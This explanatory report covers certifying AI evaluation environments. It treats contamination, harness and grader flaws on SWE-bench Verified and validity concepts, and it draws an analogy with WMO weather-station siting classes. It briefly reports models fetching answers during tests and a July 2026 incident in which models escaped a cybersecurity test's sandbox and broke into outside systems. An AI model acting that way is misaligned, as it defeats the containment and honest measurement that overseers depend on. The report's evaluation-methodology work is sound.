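# Certifying the validity of AI evaluation environments: contamination, tooling and deployment fidelity

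## What is an evaluation environment, and what would a certificate say about it?

In an AI evaluation, people give an AI system a set of tasks and score what it does. A set of tasks with a fixed scoring method is called a benchmark. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare products, and governments and AI companies consult them when they judge whether a system is dangerous. The score depends on both the system and the evaluation environment, which consists of the tasks, the software through which the system works, its tools and network access, its time and spending limits, and the grading method.

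Some fields check the conditions of a measurement separately from the instrument. Weather services, for example, grade a thermometer's surroundings from 1 to 5 by how well they suit the measurement. In a similar arrangement for AI, someone would examine an evaluation environment and certify that it suits a stated purpose. Following a single test from start to finish is the easiest way to see what that person would have to examine.

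### One attempt at a software repair

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, which OpenAI published in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. Each task starts from an issue, a written report of a fault or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The projects' developers have already resolved all of these issues. In one, the login code of Django, a toolkit for building websites, queried the database even when there was no username to look up. Django's developers fixed this by adding two lines that make the code stop early if the username or password is missing.

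According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model under test receives the issue's text and the repository (the project's complete code) as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch (a set of changes to the code).

A language model only reads and writes text, so other software, called a harness or scaffold, has to connect it to the repository. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), the harness assembles a prompt from the task, the list of available tools and the record of earlier steps. It picks out any command in the model's reply, runs it and returns the result. It also handles errors, shortens the record when it grows too long, and stops after some number of steps. On the Django task, a model might search for the login function, open the file, edit it and run the project's existing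 tests. Each step uses part of a budget, which the evaluator sets in steps, minutes, money or tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). The evaluator also decides whether the model can reach the internet, where the real fix has been public for years.

Once the model has finished, the grader runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and pass if the fault is gone. Tests in the second group pass both before and after a proper fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it gets credit for. What the model wrote about its own work does not affect the score. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but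 the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

According to *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), the grader in interactive benchmarks often runs only when the agent ends the session in a particular way. A harness that ends sessions differently can prevent grading, and evaluators usually record the missing grade as a failure.

People use the word "environment" in different ways. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) limits it to the task setting, such as a terminal or a video game, and lists harness, scoring and tool access separately. A wider sense that includes all of these suits certification better, because a fault in any of them can change the score.

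### How the score can mislead

A model that scores 60% on this benchmark may have passed some tasks because it had already seen the fixes, since developers train models on public code. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three other models over as many as 15 turns per task. Given the Django task's identifier and part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix, with the right file, the right function and the early stop. All three models could recall a fix or the exact wording of an issue for at least some tasks. This kind of access to test tasks, answers or close variants is called contamination. It can also happen during the test. NIST, the US standards institute, found models downloading newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to two students who both score 92% in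 an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. Recall under questioning proves that a model was exposed to a task, but it doesn't show how many of the model's passes depended on such exposure.

An environment can also limit a model's performance. A long repair may produce a longer record than the model can take in at once, so some harnesses use compaction, which condenses the record while keeping what matters for the task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity exercises with compaction than without it. A harness that lacks it would therefore understate the model's ability. Software repair scores also vary by harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same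 general kind.

The grader also rejects some correct patches. One task, from the code checker Pylint, is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the developers chose for their own fix and never mentioned in the issue. A model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails with an import error. This happens because developers write tests to check one specific change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, and have no reason to make them accept every other correct solution.

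OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. The reviewers took only tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, so this percentage can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task is sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are seriously flawed.

A project might also reject a patch that passes every test. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three of the 12 projects. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did not tell them who or what had written each patch. To check the reviewers' consistency, it also resubmitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and the maintainers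 accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some refusals were over style, and others were because the patch did not fix the problem or broke other code. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

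METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which it had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI's engineers judged the tests for tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas the maintainers judged particular patches. A patch that fails a flawed test may also be wrong for other reasons. Twenty-seven issues are also too few to establish how often the grader rejects valid patches.

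### Three kinds of validity

AI researchers have borrowed vocabulary from psychologists, who faced similar problems in testing people. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines a construct as an unobservable attribute or trait that a test is meant to measure. Here it might be the ability to repair faults in unfamiliar code. Construct validity is the degree to which the test captures that trait and not something else. Under the scoring guide in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a sound study should therefore test alternative explanations for its results, including memorization. A recalled Django fix weakens construct validity because the score counts memory as skill. The Pylint task also weakens it, but by understating skill, because it penalises a model for not guessing a name.

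Internal validity is the degree to which an experiment correctly identifies the cause of its result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which builds on a scheme by the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell, applies the idea to experiments in which some people have access to an AI system and others do not. Such an experiment has internal validity if the access alone explains the difference between the groups. The idea also applies to comparing two models on a benchmark. If model A ran in a harness with compaction and model B in one without, A's higher score may come from the harness.

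External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. Results from twelve open-source Python projects, for example, are limited evidence about how a model will handle a bank's private code in another language. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) warns that a model that does well on leaderboards may still fail once a company connects it to its own data, filters and multi-step workflows.

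METR's result could show a problem with either construct or external validity. If "repair" was always supposed to mean a change that maintainers accept, the tests measure the wrong thing, which is a problem with construct validity. If it meant a change that makes the tests pass, the score is sound but doesn't generalize to real projects, which is a problem with external validity.

### Why validity belongs to a claim

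The same environment can therefore be adequate for one conclusion but not another. OpenAI distinguishes claims about the best a model can do from claims that one model outperforms another. The first kind requires the strongest credible harness and budget, while the second requires tasks, scoring and budget to stay fixed. A plain harness shared by all the models may be adequate for ranking them but still understate what each can do.

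Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this relation as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where *M(F)* is the measured result for a set of models *F*, *A* stands for additional assumptions and *I* is the inference that someone wants to draw. The measurement implies the conclusion only together with the assumptions, so any doubt about the assumptions passes to the conclusion. They set out four steps for checking an inference: define it, specify the conditions under which it would be valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to fit the evidence.

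The claim that a model with a score of 60% can resolve 60% of the issues in open-source Python projects generalises from a sample of tasks to a wider population. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider this kind of generalisation safe if the tasks are independent of the model (it did not train on them), are drawn independently from one population, and are numerous enough. This claim also requires the test results to match the maintainers' judgment of what counts as resolved.

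The number of tasks is adequate. With 500 independent tasks, the standard error of a 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% margin is roughly 4 points either way. The other conditions are less well met. OpenAI's questioning showed that models had seen some of the tasks, and issues from only 12 projects are hardly independent draws from all open-source Python code. The 24-point disagreement between tests and maintainers is several times larger than the sampling error. The score therefore supports only a narrower claim, that in this harness and with this budget, the model produced patches that passed the tests for 60% of these 500 issues, some of which it may have seen in training.

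This way of thinking has a long history in psychology. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes it from Samuel Messick, who held that researchers should validate the inferences drawn from a test score, not the test itself. Others, including Song, Xue and colleagues in *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), treat validity as a property of the instrument and define it as how well an assessment tool measures what it claims to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as complementary, and a certifier could use both. A missing file or a test that no reasonable patch can pass weakens almost any claim based on the score, and an inspector can find such faults without knowing what the score is for. But even if every test worked, the inspector would still not know whether the score supports a claim that maintainers would merge the patches.

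### Ratings, audits, certificates and accreditation

A certificate is a statement by a responsible body that an environment met stated requirements, for a stated use and period. For the repair benchmark, the certifier would have to specify the version of the tasks and tests, the harness, the tools, the network access and the budget. It would also have to state what is being certified, for instance that the environment is fit for comparing how often models produce patches that pass the tests. The certificate would not be a judgement on any model. Contamination during the test is hard to certify this way, as Angulo and colleagues argue, because whether a model looks up an answer depends on the model and the run. The benchmark's developers cannot rule it out in advance, so the evidence has to accompany each score.

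A rating is a grade or label that anyone can give against stated criteria, as weather services do with their measuring sites. An audit is an examination that ends in findings. OpenAI's review of the 138 tasks was an audit, and it led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a defined kind of work. In August 2026, for example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service recognized PECB, a certification company, as competent to certify people who implement and audit AI systems (PECB, 2026).

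A web search in October 2026 turned up no certificate in force for an AI evaluation environment. The search did not cover the catalogues of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or of national schemes, so one may exist there. The certificates and accreditations that did turn up apply to other things:

- BSI, the British standards body, certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI.
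- CREST, a cybersecurity body, accredits firms that test AI systems for security, as Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports.
- ANAB (2026), a US accreditation body, has accredited an inspection programme that the chip maker NVIDIA runs for the safety of robots and other physical AI systems.

Checklists, labels and reporting formats exist for the environments themselves, but they leave the reader to decide whether a score supports a claim. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes one such format, which draws on recommendations from 52 studies. Angulo and colleagues offer a form with four fields: the groups of tasks tested, the effort spent drawing out the model's ability, the controls against contamination, and whether the evaluator regenerated the tasks. The form accepts "unknown" as an answer. Two outside coders applied the underlying scheme to 41 published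 documents and found that only 13% reported the budget behind a score, although the coders often disagreed about how the scheme applied.

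## How do weather services grade a measuring site, and do the grades predict error?

The French weather service began grading its measuring sites in 1998, and several other countries now use a version of its scheme. An inspector measures how far an instrument stands from walls, paving and trees, then assigns the site a class from 1 to 5. The poorer classes come with an estimate of the extra error to expect. Researchers have since compared an early version of the classes with decades of US temperature records. Poorly sited stations showed distorted trends in daily highs and lows, but the distortions nearly cancelled out when the highs and lows were averaged. A change of thermometer accounts for much of the pattern.

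### From exposure rules to classes

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, publishes rules on where to place instruments. Many stations don't meet these rules, often because the local geography makes compliance impossible. According to WMO's *Siting Classifications for Surface Observing Stations on Land*, people usually pay more attention to the instrument than to its surroundings, although the surroundings are often what distorts the result.

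Michel Leroy of Météo-France, the French weather service, developed a way to record how far each site falls short. His *Siting classification for Surface Observing Stations on Land* dates the first version to 1998. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, used it to choose sites for a new climate network. A WMO commission approved a revised version in 2010, and ISO published that version as an international standard, ISO 19289, *Air quality — Meteorology — Siting classifications for surface observing stations on land* (2015). ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and left it unchanged. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text as *Air Quality — Meteorology — Siting Classifications for Surface Observing Stations on Land* (2024).

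A class 1 site can serve as a reference. A class 5 site has nearby obstacles that make it unsuitable for measurements meant to represent a wide area (at least tens of square kilometres). The main distances and error estimates for temperature and precipitation are as follows.

| Class | Thermometer: distance from heat sources | Added uncertainty | Rain gauge: distance from obstacles | Added uncertainty |
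|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 100 m | none given | 2 to 4 times their height, all of similar height | none given |
| 2 | more than 30 m | none given | at least 2 times their height | up to 5% |
| 3 | more than 10 m | up to 1 °C | more than their height | up to 15% |
| 4 | closer, within area limits | up to 2 °C | more than half their height | up to 25% |
| 5 | fails class 4 | up to 5 °C | less than half their height | up to 100% |

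Heat sources include buildings, concrete and car parks. The same distances apply to lakes and ponds unless open water is typical of the region. In class 1, no shadow may fall on the instrument when the sun is more than 5° above the horizon. The limit is 7° in classes 2 and 3, and 20° in class 4. Classes 1 and 2 also require flat ground with plants under 10 cm high.

A heat source counts only if it covers enough ground. For class 2, it has to cover more than 10% of the circle within 30 m of the thermometer, 5% of the ring between 5 and 10 m, or 1% of the circle within 5 m. A garden path 25 m away would therefore not count. In class 4, heat sources may be beside the thermometer, as long as they cover less than half of the circle within 10 m and less than 30% of the circle within 3 m.

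The rules for rain gauges differ because wind is the largest source of error, as the gauge disturbs the air flowing around it. Low obstacles of even height on all sides help by slowing the wind, while uneven ones create turbulence. A gauge without such surroundings can also reach class 1 if it has an artificial wind shield and every obstacle is at least four times its own height away from the gauge.

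The standard also has rules for sunshine, solar radiation and wind. The wind rules are the hardest to meet. The distance from a class 1 wind mast to an obstacle must be at least 30 times the obstacle's height, so a 10 m tree has to be at least 300 m away.

### A station beside a car park

Suppose that a thermometer stands 20 m from the straight edge of a large car park. It fails class 1 at once, and it looks as if it must also fail class 2, which calls for 30 m. But that depends on how much of the 30 m circle the car park fills. The part inside the circle is a segment with the area

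$$R^2 \arccos\left(\frac{d}{R}\right) - d\sqrt{R^2 - d^2},$$

where *R* is the radius of 30 m and *d* is the distance of 20 m. This comes to about 310 m² out of 2,827 m², or 11%, which is just over the limit of 10%. The site therefore fails class 2. No part of the car park lies within 10 m, so the thermometer gets class 3 if the other conditions hold, with an added uncertainty of up to 1 °C. A smaller car park at the same distance that filled only 8% of the circle would leave the site in class 2.

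The same station has a rain gauge 6 m from a wall whose top is 10 m higher than the gauge. The distance is between half that height and the full height, so the gauge gets class 4 and an added uncertainty of up to 25%. Moving it 5 m further from the wall would raise it to class 3.

If someone needs a single number for the station, they can use its worst class, which here is 4. Anyone who only wants temperatures should use the thermometer's own class instead.

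### Why the scheme is so simple

WMO gives a site a separate class for each quantity measured there and treats the overall number as optional. AI certifiers could borrow the rule that the worst class sets the overall number, although readers could not tell from that number alone which fault caused it.

WMO also recommends a full description of every site, but these descriptions can become too complex for everyday use, which is why the classes exist. Météo-France needs about two hours to classify a station. WMO's experts kept the scheme this quick by leaving out several things that affect the error. Wind, for example, carries warm air away from a thermometer near a car park, but a class that accounted for wind would change with the weather. Leroy adds that the air may be still when temperatures reach their extremes.

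The experts also considered recording each site's purpose but decided against it because many sites serve several purposes and gain new ones over time, according to WMO's question-and-answer page, *Siting Classification for Surface Observing Stations on Land*. In effect, the scheme judges every site only by whether its readings represent a wide area, so a thermometer beside a motorway could be in class 5 and still be in the right place for predicting ice on the road. Inspectors can add the letter S to class 4 or 5, as in "4S", to mark a special environment or use. Sites in cities and rough terrain often need it.

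Natural hills do not count against a site if they are far away and typical of the area. The inspector considers them typical if moving the station by 500 m would not change its class.

A site's surroundings change as trees grow and people put up buildings, so WMO recommends a visual check every year, a new classification if anything relevant has changed, and a complete update at least every five years. Leroy reports that the inspections often led Météo-France to improve its sites. At Saint-Sulpice, for instance, woods near the wind mast had put the station in class 4. Météo-France set up a new station 60 m away, further from the trees, and it reached class 3.

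WMO acknowledges that people may use the class numbers to rank stations, and writes that this "is not the purpose and should be avoided." The UK's Met Office quotes this warning in *In depth*, a reply to online critics of its stations. The Met Office points out that shade when the sun is low is the most common reason for a high class number in Britain, and that it also inspects its equipment under a separate scheme, with grades from "Excellent" to "Unsatisfactory."

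The warning is reasonable for a site with a special purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme, because a lower class number is better for the one claim that the scheme tests. WMO suggests that a network could set a maximum class number for admission, which uses the classes as a ranking. Its 2010 text even advised against taking measurements at class 5 sites, though the ISO version leaves that phrase out.

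### Grading the instrument separately

The siting class does not cover the thermometer itself, so Météo-France added a second grade, from A to E, for the quality of the instrument and its upkeep. Experts at a WMO meeting on both schemes considered the siting classes ready for approval but wanted more work on the instrument grades.

WMO's own version has four measurement quality classes. *Measurement Quality Classifications for Surface Observing Stations on Land* (Premec, 2019) gives target uncertainties for air temperature of 0.3 °C in class A, 0.5 °C in class B and 1.0 °C in class C, with calibration every one, three and five years respectively. Class D is for instruments that do worse or whose quality is unknown, such as those at crowdsourced weather stations. The scheme was still awaiting approval in March 2019. WMO's *Task Team on Classifications (TT-Class)* now maintains guidance on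 both classifications.

The targets rest on uncertainty budgets, which list each source of error with an estimated size. Premec's example for class B has 0.30 °C for the sensor, 0.09 °C for its drift over time, 0.35 °C for the screen that shields it from the sun, and 0.10 °C for the device that logs the readings. The total matches the usual rule for independent errors, the square root of the sum of the squares:

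$$\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.48 \text{ °C},$$

which rounds to 0.5 °C. Errors from siting come on top of this. For the thermometer near the car park, they could add up to 1 °C. If siting errors combine in the same way, a class B instrument there has an overall uncertainty of up to about 1.1 °C, and replacing it with a class A instrument would only reduce this to about 1.0 °C. Moving the thermometer away from the car park would help far more.

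All of this assumes the siting figures are right. They come from published studies and some comparative tests, and WMO describes them as order-of-magnitude estimates. It considers the evidence well developed for the sheltering of wind instruments and weaker for other effects.

### The dispute over US stations

The largest test of the classes came out of a dispute about climate change. The US Historical Climatology Network, a group of about 1,200 long-running stations, provides the standard record of US temperatures since 1895. From 2007, Anthony Watts led a survey in which more than 650 volunteers photographed these stations. Many of the thermometers stood close to buildings, paving or other sources of heat, and Watts suggested that the network had exaggerated recent warming.

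The volunteers rated the stations with the version of Leroy's classes that NOAA had published in 2002. Its distances resemble those of the current standard, but its error estimates are higher. It gives an error of 1 °C for class 3, at least 2 °C for class 4 and at least 5 °C for class 5, whereas the current standard gives the same figures as upper limits.

Three NOAA scientists, Menne, Williams and Palecki, made the first comparison in *On the reliability of the U.S. surface temperature record* (2010), when ratings were available for just over 40% of the stations. They counted classes 1 and 2 as good and classes 3 to 5 as poor, which gave 71 good stations and 454 poor ones. For each group, they converted the readings into departures from each station's 1971–2000 average, spread these over a map grid and calculated a national trend.

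They did this for three versions of the data. The first was unadjusted. The second corrected for the time of day at which observers read their instruments, because many had switched from the afternoon to the morning, which made the country appear to cool. For the fully adjusted version, NOAA's software also compared each station with its neighbours. If one station's readings jumped to a new level and stayed there while those of its neighbours did not, the software treated the jump as artificial and removed it. Menne and colleagues found these trends since 1980, in °C per decade:

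| Data | Daily maximum, good sites | Daily maximum, poor sites | Daily minimum, good sites | Daily minimum, poor sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Corrected for time of observation | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Fully adjusted | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Each trend has a standard error of about 0.1 °C per decade, but the differences between the two groups are less uncertain than that because both groups experienced the same national weather.

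Daily maximums at poor sites warmed only half as fast as those at good sites in the unadjusted data, while daily minimums warmed slightly faster. The photographs had suggested that poor sites would warm too fast. Menne and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a change of instrument. In the mid and late 1980s, around 60% of the stations switched from glass thermometers in wooden shelters to electronic sensors, which record lower maximums and somewhat higher minimums. The new sensors needed a cable to an indoor display. Because the cable was limited in length and hard to run under pavements and parking lots, many sensors ended up closer to buildings than the old shelters had been.

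Site and sensor therefore changed together. About 75% of the poor sites had electronic sensors, compared with 30% of the good ones. In the unadjusted data, maximums rose by 0.34 °C per decade at stations with the old shelters and by 0.11 °C at those with electronic sensors, a difference of 0.23 °C. If siting had no effect, the unequal mix of sensors would produce a gap of roughly 0.45 × 0.23, or 0.10 °C per decade, between good and poor sites. The actual gap was 0.14 °C. The 0.10 °C estimate may overstate the sensors' effect, since electronic sensors also tended to stand in worse places.

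### A larger survey

The volunteers later rated more stations and checked the earlier ratings. About a third of the stations previously counted as good turned out to be poorly sited. WMO says a station's class should not depend on who assigns it, but that consistency takes training. In the final survey, a rating counted only if two reviewers agreed with each other and with the volunteer.

Fall, Watts and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of the impacts of station exposure on the U.S. Historical Climatology*, used these ratings for 1,007 stations, 82.5% of the network. Only 80 stations were in class 1 or 2, and 61 were in class 5. They calculated trends for 1979–2008 in each class. To test whether a difference between classes could be due to chance, they shuffled the class labels 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. They also paired each of the best and worst stations with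 its nearest class 3 or 4 station. If the neighbours of the best and worst stations differed in the same way as the stations themselves, geography was the likely cause.

The paper's second author was Watts, who had first raised the suspicion of exaggerated warming. Its results mostly agree with those of Menne and colleagues. Poorer siting went with faster warming in the daily minimums and slower warming in the maximums. The adjustments reduced these differences, but some remained statistically significant. Average temperature, however, rose by about 0.32 °C per decade in every class once the data were fully adjusted.

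The average hides the problem because of how meteorologists calculate it. The daily mean is half the sum of the maximum and the minimum, while the daily range is the difference between them. Let *e*<sub>max</sub> and *e*<sub>min</sub> be the amounts by which poor siting changes the two trends. The errors in the trends of the mean and the range are then

$$e_{\text{mean}} = \frac{e_{\max} + e_{\min}}{2}, \qquad e_{\text{range}} = e_{\max} - e_{\min}.$$

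After correction for time of observation, the data from Menne and colleagues give an *e*<sub>max</sub> of −0.09 and an *e*<sub>min</sub> of +0.06. The trend in the mean is therefore off by only about −0.015 °C per decade, but the trend in the daily range is off by −0.15 °C. Fall and colleagues found the same contrast. In their fully adjusted data, the daily range grew by 0.13 °C per decade at the best sites, more than twice as fast as in any other class, and shrank at class 5 sites. The same stations can thus be adequate for measuring the trend in mean temperature but misleading about the trend in daily range.

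The cancellation did not hold over the whole period from 1895 to 2009, when the unadjusted average temperature rose about twice as fast at class 5 sites as at the best ones. The full adjustments removed this difference, but anyone using the raw data would have had good reason to check the site classes.

Fall and colleagues did not separate the effect of siting from that of the sensors. They found that most of the differences left after adjustment arose around the time stations changed sensors. They also rated the sites between 2007 and 2010, and a site that was poor by then may have been good in 1979. Yearly checks would have shown which stations deteriorated and when.

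### Do well-sited stations warm more slowly?

Some of the same researchers later reached a different conclusion. Watts, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Temperature Trends Using an Unperturbed Subset of The U.S. Historical*, used Leroy's revised 2010 rules to rate 410 stations that had neither moved nor changed their time of observation between 1979 and 2008. In the raw data, average trends at the better sites were about two-thirds as large as at the others, and the difference appeared with different types of instrument. This addresses the main weakness of the earlier comparisons, but the study is a conference poster with a much smaller sample than that of Fall and colleagues, who had found differences of less than 0.05 °C per decade between classes after correcting for time of observation. Connolly and Connolly (2014), in *Has poor station quality biased U.S. temperature estimates?*,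 a draft that was not peer-reviewed, also claim that poor siting increased the unadjusted average trend, by about 32%.

Watts and colleagues also object to the adjustments, because they found that NOAA's software made the trends of good and poor stations converge closer to the trend of the poor ones. This could happen in principle, since the software compares each station with its neighbours, most of which are poor. Fall and colleagues had raised the same concern and suggested leaving the worst stations out of the comparison. The figures from Menne and colleagues give this concern little support. At their good sites, the neighbour-based adjustment changed the trend in maximum temperatures only from 0.32 to 0.35 °C per decade, and in minimum temperatures from 0.24 to 0.23 °C. They concluded that the software had not passed a warm bias from poor sites to good ones. However, their ratings were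 preliminary, so some of the sites they rated good were probably poor.

The best way to settle such a dispute is to compare the stations with a set that has none of the suspected faults. NOAA began operating such a set, the US Climate Reference Network, in 2004. NOAA chose the sites using Leroy's classes and fitted each station with three sets of instruments, so that a faulty one would stand out. The network had 40 stations at the start and 114 when Menne and colleagues wrote.

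They compared its national averages with the adjusted data from the older network for the 60 months of 2004–2008. The squared correlation was 0.998 for maximums and 0.996 for minimums, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the average difference was 0.03 °C. The close month-to-month agreement is strong evidence. The small average difference is weaker evidence because the new stations had no history. Menne and colleagues had to estimate each station's normal temperatures from older stations nearby, so the two series were not fully independent.

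NOAA argues in *Station Siting and U.S. Surface Temperature Trends (USHCN)* that this agreement supports the accuracy of the adjusted record and that poor siting has not inflated the national average trend. Watts and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2005–2014 and also found no difference in trends, but they interpret it differently. They suspect that poor siting exaggerates a trend only while temperatures are changing, and temperatures were fairly stable in that decade. A comparison over a period of clear warming could separate the two explanations.

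Reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by feeding old observations into a forecasting model, also provide evidence for the earlier decades. Vose, Applequist and colleagues (2012) compared the adjusted record with six reanalyses for 1979–2008 in *An Intercomparison of Temperature Trends in the U.S. Historical Climatology Network*. The adjusted record showed warming of 0.327 °C per decade, and the reanalyses showed 0.342 °C on average. If poor siting had inflated the adjusted trend by half, as a ratio of two-thirds would imply, the reanalyses should have shown much less warming, unless they shared the error.

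### The size of the error

A thermometer that always reads 1 °C too warm still gives the correct trend, because the error is the same at the start and the end. The trend is affected only if the error changes, for example when the station gets a new sensor or a car park is built nearby. Menne and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why siting had so little visible effect. A site's present class is therefore a poor guide to the error in its long-term trend, and researchers need the station's history to judge that error.

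The class should be a better guide to error in the readings, since the standard's estimates refer to that error. Fall and colleagues tested this by comparing the stations with a reanalysis that used no land-surface temperature readings. Relative to the reanalysis, class 5 stations were about 0.7 °C warmer than the best ones. Over half of this difference was due to their location in the country, which left about 0.3 °C for siting. Even that is uncertain, because separate tests for the warm and cool halves of the year could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference between class 5 stations and their neighbours. Siting made little or no difference to average temperatures in classes 1 to 4.

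This is far below the 5 °C that the rules give for class 5, but the 0.3 °C is an average over 61 stations and 30 years of all kinds of weather. WMO's figure indicates how large the error can become in bad conditions, and WMO notes that even a moderate wind reduces it. The US comparisons don't rule out an error of several degrees beside a car park on a hot, still afternoon. But subtracting 5 °C from every reading at a class 5 station would make the data much worse.

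A siting class is therefore useful as a warning, but it doesn't provide a correction. Class 5 is a reason to distrust a record high, or a trend in the daily range, until someone has examined the station more closely. The intermediate classes are weaker evidence of a problem.

An AI evaluation environment could be graded in the same way, with similar limits. An inspector who finds that a harness lacks compaction, or that a grader rejects valid patches, has reason to doubt the scores but doesn't yet know how wrong they are. The error may even run in an unexpected direction, as it did for daily maximum temperatures. To measure it, evaluators would have to run the same models in the faulty environment and in a better one, changing one thing at a time so that they can tell which change affected the scores.

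## How can an environment be checked for contamination?

An inspector checking for contamination has to ask separately whether the model could have reached the answers, whether it did, and whether that raised its score. The model can usually reach the answers to a public benchmark. Transcripts can show it looking them up during a test, but exposure in training and any effect on the score are much harder to establish. In 2026, researchers audited nine set-ups on a public leaderboard and could not rule out exposure in any of them. Their follow-up experiment on one benchmark did not establish that exposure had raised scores.

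### How exposure changes a score

Suppose that a model has had access to the answers for a share *p* of the tasks. If it solves a share *a* of the clean tasks and a share *b* of the exposed ones, its score is

$$S = (1 - p)a + pb.$$

With *a* = 0.50, *b* = 0.90 and *p* = 0.10, the score is 0.45 + 0.09, or 0.54. Without exposure the model would have scored 0.50, so exposure inflated the score by 4 percentage points. In general, the inflation is *p*(*b* − *a*), provided the exposed tasks were no easier than the others to begin with.

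The evaluator sees only *S*, and a model that has seen no answers but solves 54% of clean tasks gets the same score. Even widespread exposure may inflate the score little, because *b* is close to *a* when the model can't recall the answers. The inflation is at most *p*(1 − *a*), because *b* cannot exceed 1. In this example, exposure of 1% of the tasks could add at most half a percentage point.

Even modest inflation can reverse a ranking. A model that scores 0.52 without having seen any of the tasks would rank below the model that scored 0.54, although it is better on clean tasks. The same leak may help some models more than others. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that inflation grows with both the amount of contamination and model size.

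### Five kinds of contamination

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by the precautions that fail to stop it.

| Type | What reached the model | Precaution that fails | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task itself, exact or reworded | None yet taken | Keeping the tasks private |
| Derivative | The documents from which the authors wrote the task | Keeping the tasks private | Tracing sources, or requiring the model to combine several |
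| Temporal | The outcome of a question that was open when the sources appeared | Tracing sources | Asking about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | Many tasks built on the same pattern | Writing new tasks after training ended | Altering names and numbers, or generating fresh tasks |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Every precaution about training data | Isolation, a clean environment and transcript review |

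Keeping a benchmark's questions private prevents only direct contamination, where a model trains on the questions themselves. For example, if a private medical benchmark bases its questions on published case reports, a model may have trained on those reports from the web without ever seeing a question.

A model can find an answer during the test, either in the environment itself (for instance, in the version history of the code it is repairing) or on the web. In the extreme case, the model breaks through the barriers around the test. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the isolated area they were supposed to work in, and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether this break-in gave them an answer key.

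### Could the model have reached the answers?

An inspector can often check an environment for contamination using public documents and code, without access to the model. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) checked nine configurations this way on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks AI agents on coding, web navigation, science and customer service. A configuration is a benchmark and the harness or harnesses used to run it.

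Each configuration was checked for three channels of contamination. The training check covered whether the tasks and solutions were public, whether someone could match the solutions to the tasks, and whether both appeared early enough for the model to have trained on them. The check for retrieval during the test covered whether the model had a search tool, whether the prompt contained text it could search for, and whether there was evidence that nothing blocked the search. The check for leakage through the harness covered whether reference answers or hidden test material had entered the prompts, the examples or the grader's inputs.

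They rated each channel open, partial, closed or unknown, and none of the 27 ratings was "closed":

- Training exposure was partial in all nine configurations, because nobody had established that the material was early enough for the models in question.
- Retrieval was open in seven configurations and partial in two.
- Leakage through the harness was open in four, partial in two and unknown in three.

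No channel was rated closed, partly because the rules required complete evidence against exposure and never counted missing records as such evidence. This standard is sensible for a certifier, but it is very hard to meet, so the ratings can't be used to estimate how often contamination occurs.

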